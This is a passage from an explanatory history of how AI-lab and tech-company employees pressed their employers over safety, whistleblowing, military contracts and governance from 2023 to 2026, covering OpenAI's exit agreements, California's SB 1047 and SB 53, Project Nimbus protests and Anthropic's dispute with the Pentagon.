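Shear said at the time that he would not have taken the job unless the board supported selling OpenAI's models. The directors had not cancelled a product or asked for a pause. The letter therefore did not defeat a plan to slow down, although some people assumed it had when a nonprofit's directors lost to a popular chief executive.

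It is unclear whether the signers were choosing speed over safety. Sutskever, who had spent months on AI safety, signed because he thought OpenAI would otherwise collapse. Leike was not on an early list of signers but publicly called for the board to resign. When about 700 people had signed, the list included five of the nine people still at OpenAI who had worked on one of its papers about understanding how language models work. That was noticeably lower than the roughly 90% across the company, but nine people are too few to prove much, and some may have signed later.

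Whatever the staff intended, they removed a restraint on OpenAI, so the result counts as a move toward faster development. OpenAI had told the public that its directors could dismiss the chief executive if he put the mission at risk. They used that power once, and within five days most of them had lost their seats. The new directors had the same legal powers, but they knew that employees, investors and Microsoft could together reverse such a decision. The settlement brought some small gains for oversight, including an anonymous whistleblower hotline and a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, but these do not make up for a board that would find it much harder to remove Altman a second time.

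How much this mattered depends on what would have happened if the directors had refused to reinstate Altman. Most of the staff might have followed him to Microsoft, which already supplied OpenAI's computers and held broad rights to its technology. The move would have delayed their work by some months while people changed jobs, lawyers argued and researchers rebuilt their tools. After that, the same people would have been doing the same work at an ordinary company whose directors had no special duty to humanity. The delay would have been a small gain for caution, but losing any nonprofit control over the work would have done greater and more lasting harm.

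The threat may also have been partly a bluff. If half the staff had stayed, Shear would have run a smaller OpenAI with a board that had proved it could act, while Altman built a rival at Microsoft or revived Phoenix with investors' money. The board would have kept its authority, but one more company would have joined the race. The founding of Anthropic suggests that this could have been a serious drawback.

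A merger with Anthropic was the outcome most likely to slow AI development, because it would have combined two competitors into one lab under leaders who had left OpenAI over safety. It was also the outcome least likely to happen, since Anthropic saw serious obstacles and the plan would not have stopped OpenAI's researchers from leaving for Microsoft.

The letter therefore probably had little effect on the pace of research over the following year, since Altman and most of his researchers would have continued their work somewhere. It did more to weaken the idea that a small board could restrain a frontier lab against the wishes of its staff. The directors could have strengthened their position by sharing their evidence with senior researchers on the first day. Sutskever told the court in 2026 that the directors had been inexperienced, rushed, and relied on "legal advice that wasn't very good".

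## Campaigns by lab staff for the right to warn and for regulation, 2024 and 2025

In the two years after Altman's reinstatement, some OpenAI staff who worried about safety took their case to reporters, legislators and the courts. Most had already left the company. They first had to win the freedom to speak, because OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to promise never to criticise it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

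OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, which work much like shares. Units vest once an employee has worked long enough to earn them, and employees generally expect to keep what has vested. But according to a termination letter obtained by Vox and quoted on Hasnain's personal website, departing OpenAI staff had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. The release contained a non-disparagement clause, which forbids current or former employees to criticise the company.

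Vox revealed the arrangement on 17 May 2024, three days after Sutskever and Leike announced they were leaving. Willison (2024) quotes Vox's finding that the clause lasted for life and that admitting the agreement existed would violate it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose equity probably worth millions of dollars. Kokotajlo had refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

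The secrecy caused additional harm. If former employees can mention such a clause, outsiders know not to take their silence as a lack of concern. OpenAI's terms prohibited mentioning it, so a legislator could not tell whether someone who left quietly had no concerns or had signed the clause.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and called the situation "one of the few times i've been genuinely embarrassed running openai", according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Vox then obtained company documents with his signature, which Gizmodo took as a sign that he had known. He may not have read every term, but his signature weakens his claim that he didn't know. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and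 that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company released most of them from the non-disparagement clause. OpenAI also removed the clause from its exit paperwork for employees who left later.

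OpenAI had kept this rule for five years and dropped it within a week of the first story, so publicity was very probably the cause, even if Kwon's team had already started looking into it. Reporters got the story from Kokotajlo's refusal and a large leak of documents, and employees then raised it with the company. OpenAI also lost little by giving up a threat that it said it had never carried out and that no product or sale depended on.

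### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies know far more than anyone else about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work, but have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public. They argued that until governments oversee the companies properly, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stop them from doing so. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws don't help much, because these mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signers involved no illegal act.

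They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not use any agreement to stop people from criticising it over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay or equity.
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff take concerns to any of those bodies or to the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
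4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signers accepted that staff should first try an anonymous process if an adequate one existed, but wanted them to remain free to go public if none did.

Eleven of the thirteen signers were current or former OpenAI employees. Five former employees, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, gave their names, while two other former employees and all four current ones stayed anonymous. The other two signers were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously been at Anthropic. Nanda was the only current employee of any lab to sign by name. Seven months earlier, nearly everyone at OpenAI had openly signed a letter supporting their chief executive.

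Companies adopted parts of the list. OpenAI had already met most of the first principle. Anthropic wrote into its safety policy in October 2024 that it would not use non-disparagement terms to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. For the second principle, the signers had wanted reports of dangers to reach regulators and independent experts as well as the company. Advocates of a California bill told the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal reporting processes. No frontier lab appears to have accepted the fourth principle, which would require a company to promise in advance to let employees sometimes decide when to reveal its secrets.

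Kokotajlo conceded to The Markup that some people who raise alarms will turn out to be wrong. He said this was one reason he wanted an independent body with enough expertise to check their claims (*Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, 2024).

### The letter for SB 1047

California's legislature was already considering Senate Bill 1047, a proposed law on frontier AI introduced in February 2024 by Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco. The bill would have required companies to test whether models costing over $100 million to train could help cause mass casualties or attacks on infrastructure. Companies would also have needed safeguards, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down.

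Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation. Anthropic asked for amendments and, after getting some of them, concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. In August Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote an open letter criticising OpenAI, their former employer. They pointed out that Altman had asked Congress for regulation in 2023, and that OpenAI claimed it was already doing most of what the bill required.

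On 9 September about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta publicly supported the bill, which was waiting for Governor Gavin Newsom's signature. According to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), they wrote that the most powerful models might soon make it easier to obtain biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such harms. Leike signed, as did the head of legal at Musk's xAI and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google.

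Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it covered models based on their cost and size rather than how risky their use was, and so might give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller models became just as dangerous. The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 opponents on the industry side, and Nancy Pelosi and the mayor of San Francisco also opposed the bill. The staff who signed the letter had offered their expertise but had not threatened to withhold anything. Their letter did not prevent the veto, though it may have made it more embarrassing.

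Staff had more influence on SB 1047's whistleblower protections. The bill already had some, but in June 2024, soon after the Right to Warn letter and Vox's stories about the exit agreements, the Assembly's privacy committee recommended stronger ones. The new wording let employees report a dangerous model to the state even if it broke no law, which was the gap the letter had described. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told The Markup that she helped add the protections because industry insiders had said they felt muzzled. Her account is good evidence that insiders influenced the bill.

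To show what the clause was for, Kokotajlo pointed to a case from 2022, when Microsoft released an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without the approval that safety procedures required. He believed that SB 1047 would either have prevented the release or led an employee to report it promptly. The veto blocked the whistleblower protections along with the rest of the bill.

### What SB 53 protects

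After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts how the state should regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li, a former Google scientist who had opposed the bill, was one of the group's three leaders. The group reported in June 2025 that existing whistleblower laws tend to cover only violations of law. For example, releasing a model without following the company's own safety policy might be clearly dangerous but still legal.

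Wiener's next bill, SB 53, would mostly have required companies to publish information. Large developers would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents to the state. In the April 2025 version, any employee could report a "critical risk". The bill's sponsors argued that engineers would probably be the first to notice a danger, and that their contracts might forbid them from telling anyone, even a government.

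Wiener accepted major changes between 2 and 5 September. These included removing independent audits, cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removing contractors from the whistleblower rules (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

SB 53 gives different rights to different employees, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Any employee of a frontier developer may report violations of the law, including SB 53 itself. An engineer could therefore tell the state attorney general that a large lab was ignoring its published safety plan or had lied about it.

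Only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, may also report dangers that break no law. The danger must be "specific and substantial" and come from a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

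The law protects covered employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, but not those who go to the press. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reports, send them monthly updates, and tell the board about the reports every quarter.

These rules leave out many people who might notice a danger. Contractors have no protection, though labs often use them to audit models or attack them to find weaknesses. A programmer on a product team may not count as a covered employee. Nobody yet knows how broadly courts will read the term, and the institute thinks it could cover much of a lab or only part of its safety team. The law excludes harm from "lawful activity of the federal government", so it does little for staff who object to military or surveillance uses.

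The San Francisco Public Press criticised the law more harshly, reporting that it protects only people who report harm that has already happened, except when someone correctly predicts a catastrophe. The committee's analysis doesn't support this. Most of the "critical safety incidents" that companies must report do involve actual harm, but to be protected, a covered employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic danger exists. Even so, the threshold is high enough to discourage people from reporting, because few engineers could say whether a flaw in a model might kill 50 people or 20. New York already protects staff who report a serious danger to even one person.

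The penalties are also weak. California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, a negligible amount for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. An employee who sues could win damages or a court order to stop the retaliation, so a lawsuit is the more serious threat.

Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, still called the law a step forward, partly because it requires employers to tell staff about their rights. The law would probably cover an incident like the one in India only if a large lab had promised in its published plan not to release models without approval, in which case an employee could report the broken promise. A few thousand people using an early chatbot would hardly count as a catastrophic risk.

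Business groups had wanted the protections narrowed further or removed. The California Chamber of Commerce and two trade associations argued that existing law already covered reports of unsafe working conditions, and that researchers often disagree about what is dangerous. The point about disagreement was fair, but laws on working conditions would not clearly cover a model that helps someone outside the company make a weapon. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a youth-led group that sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that labs feared for their trade secrets and reputations, and that his group took those fears seriously.

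It is hard to trace who wrote the September changes, because Wiener could not remember the details and the legislature withheld any communications with his office. Another Encode representative told the Assembly committee on 11 September that the changes came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties, according to a transcript published by CalMatters (2025). No lab employee spoke at that hearing, though a lobbyist for Anthropic spoke in support. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) links the protections to concerns raised by staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Staff probably deserve much of the credit for both bills having a whistleblower section, but companies and the governor had more influence on its final wording.

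Saunders, Toner and Mitchell testified to a Senate committee in September 2024. Saunders described the exit agreements, and Mitchell, the former head of Google's ethics team, said that a whistleblower faces a rich company's lawyers alone. In May 2025 Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with support from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who report a serious danger to public safety, even if nobody had broken a law. Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025. That December, President Trump ordered the federal government to challenge state AI laws in court, which could put California's protections at risk before Congress has replaced them.

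### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's nonprofit still legally controlled the commercial company after the 2023 crisis. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control. The commercial company would become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. The nonprofit would receive shares in it, and investors would no longer have their returns capped.

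Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, was already suing to stop it from abandoning its original mission. In March 2025 the judge refused to block the conversion before a trial. On 11 April twelve former employees asked to submit a brief accusing OpenAI of betraying the mission that had drawn them to the company, Fortune (2025) reported. At least four of them had signed the Right to Warn letter. Todor Markov, who had moved to Anthropic, added a declaration in which he called Altman "a person of low integrity" and said Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of the exit agreements. OpenAI said Musk was suing to slow down a competitor.

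The former employees could be useful witnesses whether or not they supported Musk's motives, because they could say what OpenAI had promised people when it hired them and how seriously staff had taken the nonprofit's authority. Some might have stayed silent if OpenAI had still been threatening their equity, so the 2024 campaign probably made this one easier.

Later in April, more than 30 people, about ten of them former OpenAI employees, published an open letter called "Not For Private Gain". They addressed it to the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. Both officials supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the conversion. The signers argued that the nonprofit existed to make sure AGI benefited humanity, and that no sum of money could make up for losing control of the company most likely to build it. They asked the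 two officials to keep the nonprofit in control.

On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Taylor, the chair, said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and holding discussions with the two attorneys general.

The attorneys general probably did the most to make OpenAI change its plan, since the company could not safely restructure over their objection. Delaware's attorney general had said publicly in December 2024 that she was reviewing the plan, months before the former employees wrote to her. A coalition of California charities had also been lobbying since January. Musk's lawsuit could have left OpenAI facing years of uncertainty, and his $97.4 billion bid for its assets in February made it harder for the company to put a low value on the nonprofit's control. But he had not won an injunction when OpenAI changed its plan.

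The former employees contributed evidence and credibility. They helped shift attention from an apparent quarrel between two billionaires to a charity's promises, and gave the attorneys general a legal argument from people who knew the company. OpenAI might well have made the same concession without them. The former employees could not threaten to resign, and current staff did not organise against the plan in any comparable way. Many current employees held equity, which would be worth more if OpenAI could raise money on ordinary terms.

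Criticism continued after the May announcement. In June two watchdog groups published "The OpenAI Files", a collection of legal documents, press reports and insiders' accounts. Nolan (2025) reported that the groups used it to question OpenAI's commitment to safety and to call for reforms to its leadership and accountability.

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, after the attorneys general agreed not to oppose it. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, who must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security. A safety committee of the foundation's board can require the company to hold back a model. OpenAI also agreed to notify the attorneys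 general of important changes to its governance.

Critics argued that this was a concession in form only. Before the conversion, the nonprofit controlled the commercial arm directly, had a duty to put the mission first in everything, and was to receive any profits above the investors' cap. Afterwards, it owned about a quarter of an ordinary-looking company, the cap was gone, and directors could weigh profit in any decision they did not classify as a matter of safety or security. Almost all the same people sat on the boards of the nonprofit and the company, so they would mostly be supervising themselves. OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least two of the nonprofit's directors did not also sit on the company's board.

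This criticism is right about what the nonprofit lost, but full legal control had not been enough in 2023. The new terms at least let two state officials enforce specific safety promises, which staff and investors cannot cancel by threatening to leave. The result was more cautious than the plan of December 2024, and former employees can claim modest credit for that. But it also allowed faster development than the structure they had wanted to keep, because OpenAI could now raise money without a cap on investors' returns.

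## Protests at the cloud companies, 2021 to 2025

While former OpenAI staff campaigned for the right to warn, employees of Google, Amazon and Microsoft protested over which customers their companies served, as Google staff had done over Project Maven. All three companies rent out storage, computing power and AI models over the internet, so customers can use the technology in ways the companies' engineers never see. Most of these protests concerned Israel. Google and Amazon conceded nothing, but Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit.

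### What Project Nimbus allows

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing and AI to Israel's government and military for at least seven years. Google's standard terms of service forbid customers from violating people's legal rights or causing serious harm. Google has repeatedly told reporters and its own staff that these terms cover Nimbus.

The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) quotes an Israeli government overview of the contract, under which "Adjusted Terms of Service" replace the companies' own. Israel's finance ministry keeps the adjusted terms confidential. In December 2020, before Google won the work, one of its lawyers warned executives that they would have to accept "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". Israel could change the contract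 without Google's consent, and Google would have almost no way to sue over forbidden uses.

The Guardian and two Israeli news outlets uncovered more of the terms in 2025, in an investigation republished by The Wire. Israel may use any service the companies offer, as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. Google and Amazon may not suspend Israel's access, even if Israel breaches their terms of service or they change their policies. If they suspend it, they face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties.

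The companies also reportedly agreed to send Israel a coded warning if a foreign court ordered them to hand over its data and barred them from disclosing the order. For example, a payment of 1,000 shekels would indicate the United States, whose dialling code is +1. Google called the idea that it would evade its legal obligations "categorically wrong", and Amazon said it had no process for getting around such orders.

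Israeli officials wanted the ban on suspension partly because they feared the companies might give in to pressure from employees or shareholders. The clause guards against the kind of protest Google faced over Maven, though nobody has shown that the officials had Maven in mind. Google could end its work on Maven by letting an 18-month contract lapse, but to leave Nimbus early it would have to break a contract that runs until at least 2028.

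Google says Nimbus is for government ministries using its commercial cloud, and is not aimed at secret or military work connected with weapons or intelligence. That statement describes the contract's purpose but does not limit how Israel may use the service. Israel's finance ministry announced in 2021 that the deal would serve the country's "defense establishment", and Israeli security sources told journalists that the army used Nimbus data centres extensively. Their accounts don't establish which military operations, if any, depended on Google's AI.

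### No Tech for Apartheid and the sit-ins of 2024

In October 2021, more than 300 Amazon employees and nearly 100 Google employees published a letter against Nimbus, according to Common Dreams' *Amazon, Google Workers Demand Companies Sever Ties With Israeli Military* (2021). They stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. They wanted their employers to drop Nimbus and stop working with "any and all militarized organizations", in the United States or elsewhere.

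The campaign that grew around the letter, No Tech for Apartheid, started from a weak position. The companies had signed the contract five months earlier, and the letter's signers were asking them to give up a whole class of customers. Since the Maven letter, which more than 4,000 Google employees signed, Google had fired several organisers and restricted the internal channels staff used to find each other.

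The campaign grew after Israel went to war in Gaza in October 2023. Its members accused the companies of helping Israel commit genocide, which Israel denies. Two Google workers told TIME that they had resigned over Nimbus (*Google Workers Revolt Over $1.2 Billion Contract With Israel*). On 16 April 2024 employees occupied Google offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, for nearly ten hours, until police arrested nine people.

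Google fired 28 employees the next day (Alba and Love, 2024). Its head of security, Chris Rackow, wrote in a memo that protesters "took over office spaces, defaced our property, and physically impeded the work" of colleagues (SiliconANGLE, *Google fires 28 workers over sit-in protesting its business ties with Israel*, 2024). Google fired about 20 more people within a week, bringing the total to around 50. A spokesperson told Axios that every one of them had been "personally and definitively involved in disruptive activity inside our buildings" (*Google fires more employees over protest of cloud contract with Israel*, 2024).

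The fired workers disputed this in a complaint to the National Labor Relations Board, saying Google had punished them for their "participation (or perceived participation)" in a peaceful protest about their working conditions, according to the Associated Press' *Fired Google workers ousted over Israeli contract protests file complaint* (2024). A ten-hour occupation of offices seems disruptive, but Google fired more than five times as many people as the police arrested, so it must have punished many for a smaller part in the protest. The legal claim looked weak in any case, because the demand concerned a customer. The board's lawyers later rejected a similar argument from fired Microsoft employees.

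Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote to all staff that week. Most of the note, published as *Building for our AI future*, explained how Google would merge teams to build AI models faster. He ended with a warning that "this is a business", not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". Google had responded to protest in 2018 by writing AI principles, but this time the protesters won nothing. Fortune (2024) quotes their complaint that in three years they had "yet to hear from a single executive".

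### The letter at DeepMind

Nearly 200 staff at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab, signed an internal letter dated 16 May 2024, which TIME later obtained. They made up about 5% of the lab. They wrote that the letter was "not about the geopolitics of any particular conflict". They wanted DeepMind's leaders to investigate whether militaries and arms makers were using Google's cloud, cut off any military users from DeepMind's technology, and set up a body to keep such users out in future.

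The signers could cite a promise Google made when it bought DeepMind in 2014, that no military would use the lab's technology and that an independent board would oversee its ethics. According to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, the founders had turned down twice as much money from Facebook, partly because Mark Zuckerberg refused to accept such a board. The board met only once before Google replaced it with the company-wide AI principles of 2018, which did not rule out military customers. Google's cloud division then began selling DeepMind's models to governments.

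Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, answered the letter at a staff meeting in June. She said DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that cloud customers had to obey Google's terms of service. The signers had asked who could use their models, but most of her answer was about what DeepMind itself would build. Her assurance about the terms of service was weak because Nimbus had its own terms. Google employees also told TIME that the company could see little of what government customers did on its cloud.

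Three months after the letter, Google had met none of the demands. The share of DeepMind staff who signed was close to the 6% who had signed the Maven letter, and DeepMind's researchers were among the hardest people in the industry to replace. But the signers had kept their protest private and had not threatened to leave or withhold work. One employee said of military contracts, "I do think this isn't really our decision any more."

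### Google drops its pledge

Google's AI principles had, since 2018, listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. It had still been online on 30 January, according to *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025).

In the new text, Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep AI in line with users' goals, social responsibility and "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). Google also said it would consider whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks. The old principles had applied that test to technology that might cause overall harm, but had excluded weapons and abusive surveillance outright.

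Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, gave their reasons in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that governments and international bodies had since published their own standards. They also cited global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies that shared democratic values should work with governments on AI that "supports national security".

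The first reason is not very persuasive. The old weapons clause depended on a system's principal purpose, so it already allowed general-purpose models that an army might rent. Dropping it mattered most for systems built specifically for weapons. The argument about democracies is stronger, and Hassabis later repeated it to a TIME reporter, in an exchange that Lovely quotes. He denied having compromised in order to keep working on advanced AI, and said "we can't take for granted anymore democratic values are going to win out". That is a reason to work with democratic governments on defence, but it doesn't explain why Google gave up a promise to avoid surveillance that broke international norms.

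The pledge had lasted more than six years, far longer than most concessions to tech workers, but it had not kept Google out of Nimbus. By 2025 it was probably most useful as a standard that staff could hold managers to. The DeepMind signers had cited it, and an employee had used it to question Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, about Nimbus in October 2024. Removing the pledge made it easier for Google to move quickly, and it caused no revolt like the one over Maven. The clearest organised response came in 2026, when DeepMind staff in London seeking union recognition demanded that Google restore the pledge, as Middle East Eye reported in *Google DeepMind staff unionise over Israel and US military ties*.

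### Microsoft cuts off an intelligence unit

Microsoft lost the Nimbus bid, partly because Google and Amazon were willing to accept Israel's conditions, but it had separate contracts with the Israeli military. Some of its workers formed No Azure for Apartheid, named after Microsoft's cloud platform, and demanded that the company end all ties with the Israeli military.

Microsoft treated protesters much as Google had. It fired two employees over the 2024 protest at its headquarters that the labour board's lawyers later considered. In April 2025 it ended the employment of two engineers who had interrupted its fiftieth-anniversary celebration, one of whom had already given notice. That August, police arrested 18 people at a protest at the headquarters. A few days later, protesters occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the company fired four employees over that month's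 protests.

In early 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI products had risen almost 200-fold after the Hamas attack of October 2023. In May Microsoft (2025) announced that it had looked into concerns from employees and the public by interviewing dozens of staff and hiring an outside firm. It said it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. This was weak reassurance, because Microsoft admitted that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own machines.

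On 6 August The Guardian and its Israeli partners published a much more specific allegation, that Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, was using Azure to store recordings of millions of phone calls that Palestinians made each day. People in the unit described its goal as "a million calls an hour", according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. Microsoft's terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, and the company hired a law firm to investigate within ten days.

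On 25 September Smith told employees that Microsoft had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. In the email, published as *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith wrote that the company's business records supported parts of the report, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands. Investigators had not looked at the stored data, because Microsoft treats customers' content as private.

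Microsoft's decision restricted how a military could use AI, though much less than the campaign wanted. Microsoft kept its other Israeli defence business, including cybersecurity. The surveillance probably continued. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, weeks before Microsoft acted, and intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Amazon and Google had agreed never to cut Israel off, and by May 2026 Israeli defence units had moved much of their other cloud work to them, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026).

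Microsoft finished its inquiry in June 2026 without changing its findings. In the *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company promised closer checks before it signs national security contracts and described a new channel for staff to report misuse of its technology anonymously. The head of its Israeli business had announced his departure the month before. No Azure for Apartheid was still protesting that week outside a Microsoft conference in San Francisco, as Davies and Abraham (2026) reported in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*.

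### Staff, journalists and investors

The journalists have the best claim to credit for Microsoft's decision. Staff had protested for more than a year, and the review their concerns helped prompt had found nothing wrong. Microsoft cut off the services seven weeks after The Guardian's article. Smith thanked the newspaper and explained that its outside sources had information Microsoft could not get without reading a customer's data.

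Smith had an obvious reason to thank reporters rather than the people who had just occupied his office. The protests had made the contracts an issue inside the company before the article came out. Smith had discussed them at a staff meeting, and his email acknowledged that "many of you care about this topic". The Guardian's reporting also drew on leaked Microsoft documents, so someone with inside access may have done more to change the company's policy than any of the public protests.

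The influence of investors is harder to assess. The Guardian described pressure from both investors and employees, but Smith did not mention investors in his email, and Microsoft later listed shareholders only among those who had raised concerns. European law may have mattered more, because Microsoft was holding the recordings in the Netherlands, where they could have exposed it to legal action.

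This pressure would not have worked as easily at Google or Amazon. Microsoft could enforce its ordinary terms against one unit of its customer and keep most of that customer's business, while Google and Amazon had reportedly signed contracts giving up the right to do the same. Exposing a breach of their terms might embarrass them, but they would have to pay if they acted on it.

### Amazon staff object to the pace of AI

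In November 2025 more than 1,000 Amazon employees signed an open letter against what they called the company's "warp-speed approach" to AI, which they said treated any cost as justified. They warned that it would do "staggering damage" to democracy, their jobs and the planet. Amazon had announced about 14,000 office job cuts the month before. The signers accused the company of abandoning its climate goals to build AI, pushing staff to use it while planning to employ fewer of them, and helping to create "a more militarized surveillance state", Fortune (2025) reported.

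Their demands were narrower than the warning. They wanted Amazon to run its data centres on clean energy and to prevent its AI from being used for violence, surveillance or mass deportation. They also called for "ethical AI working groups" to give employees a say in how the company used AI, according to LeadDev's *Amazon employees demand a voice in AI decisions amid layoff fears* (2025). They did not ask for a pause, and they argued for slowing down because of concerns about jobs, climate and civil liberties, not the danger of losing control of a powerful model.

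Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, which organised the 2025 letter, had pressed the company successfully before. In 2019 more than 8,000 staff signed a climate letter under their own names, and the day before a planned walkout, Amazon promised to reach net-zero emissions by 2040. Amazon fired two of the group's leaders in 2020. The 2025 signers gave only their job titles, which ranged from senior engineer to warehouse worker, according to HR Grapevine's *1,000 Amazon staff sign letter to raise alarm over AI impact* (2025). More than 2,400 people outside Amazon, including some at Google and Apple, supported the letter.

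Kanchwala (2025), in *Warp-Speed AI Approach Will Do Staggering Damage To Jobs & Earth*, reported that 1,039 employees had signed and that the number was rising. That was fewer than one in a thousand of Amazon's 1.53 million staff, though most of those work in warehouses and delivery. The signers included people who build AI systems, but they had not threatened to stop. Amazon replied that it was still committed to its 2040 climate goal, and it does not appear to have set up the working groups.

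## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and the staff letters of 2026

In most earlier disputes, tech workers asked their employers to give up a customer that managers wanted to keep. Early in 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, a frontier lab, themselves refused the Pentagon's conditions for using its AI model, Claude, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using it. Staff at OpenAI and Google then asked their own leaders to refuse the same conditions, but both companies signed with the Pentagon. OpenAI reopened its contract after a public backlash.

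### The demand and the two red lines

American military and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how relations broke down. In autumn 2025 the two sides were discussing a new military platform for Claude when the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. It wanted an "any lawful use" clause, which lets a government use a model for anything the law permits, without further limits from the company. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put the clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

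Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, which became known as its red lines. It would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human oversight. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, and that Congress had written surveillance law before AI changed what was possible. A promise to obey the law would therefore not prevent all mass surveillance. In Nolan's example, agencies may buy data about Americans from commercial brokers, and AI can combine those scattered records into a detailed picture of someone's life.

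Anthropic's red lines were only contractual terms. The company could not see what the military did with Claude, or alter or shut down a model it had delivered. Some campaigners also thought it was asking for very little. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 270 groups, called its standards "a bare minimum of responsible conduct" (Day and Manson, 2026, *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*). Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because current models were not reliable enough, so a more reliable model might remove the objection.

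Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he threatened either to label the company a "supply chain risk" or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats contradicted each other, since together they implied that Claude was both dangerous and necessary. On 26 February Amodei replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day Trump issued his order to federal agencies, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

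Amodei and Anthropic's other leaders made this decision, and no petition or threat by their staff is known to have forced it. But an earlier collective action may deserve some credit. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI together to run a lab by their own standards, so five years later at least one leading lab had executives who would refuse to give up these limits. The company argued that doing so would "erode the very purpose" of founding it.

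### The Pentagon's argument

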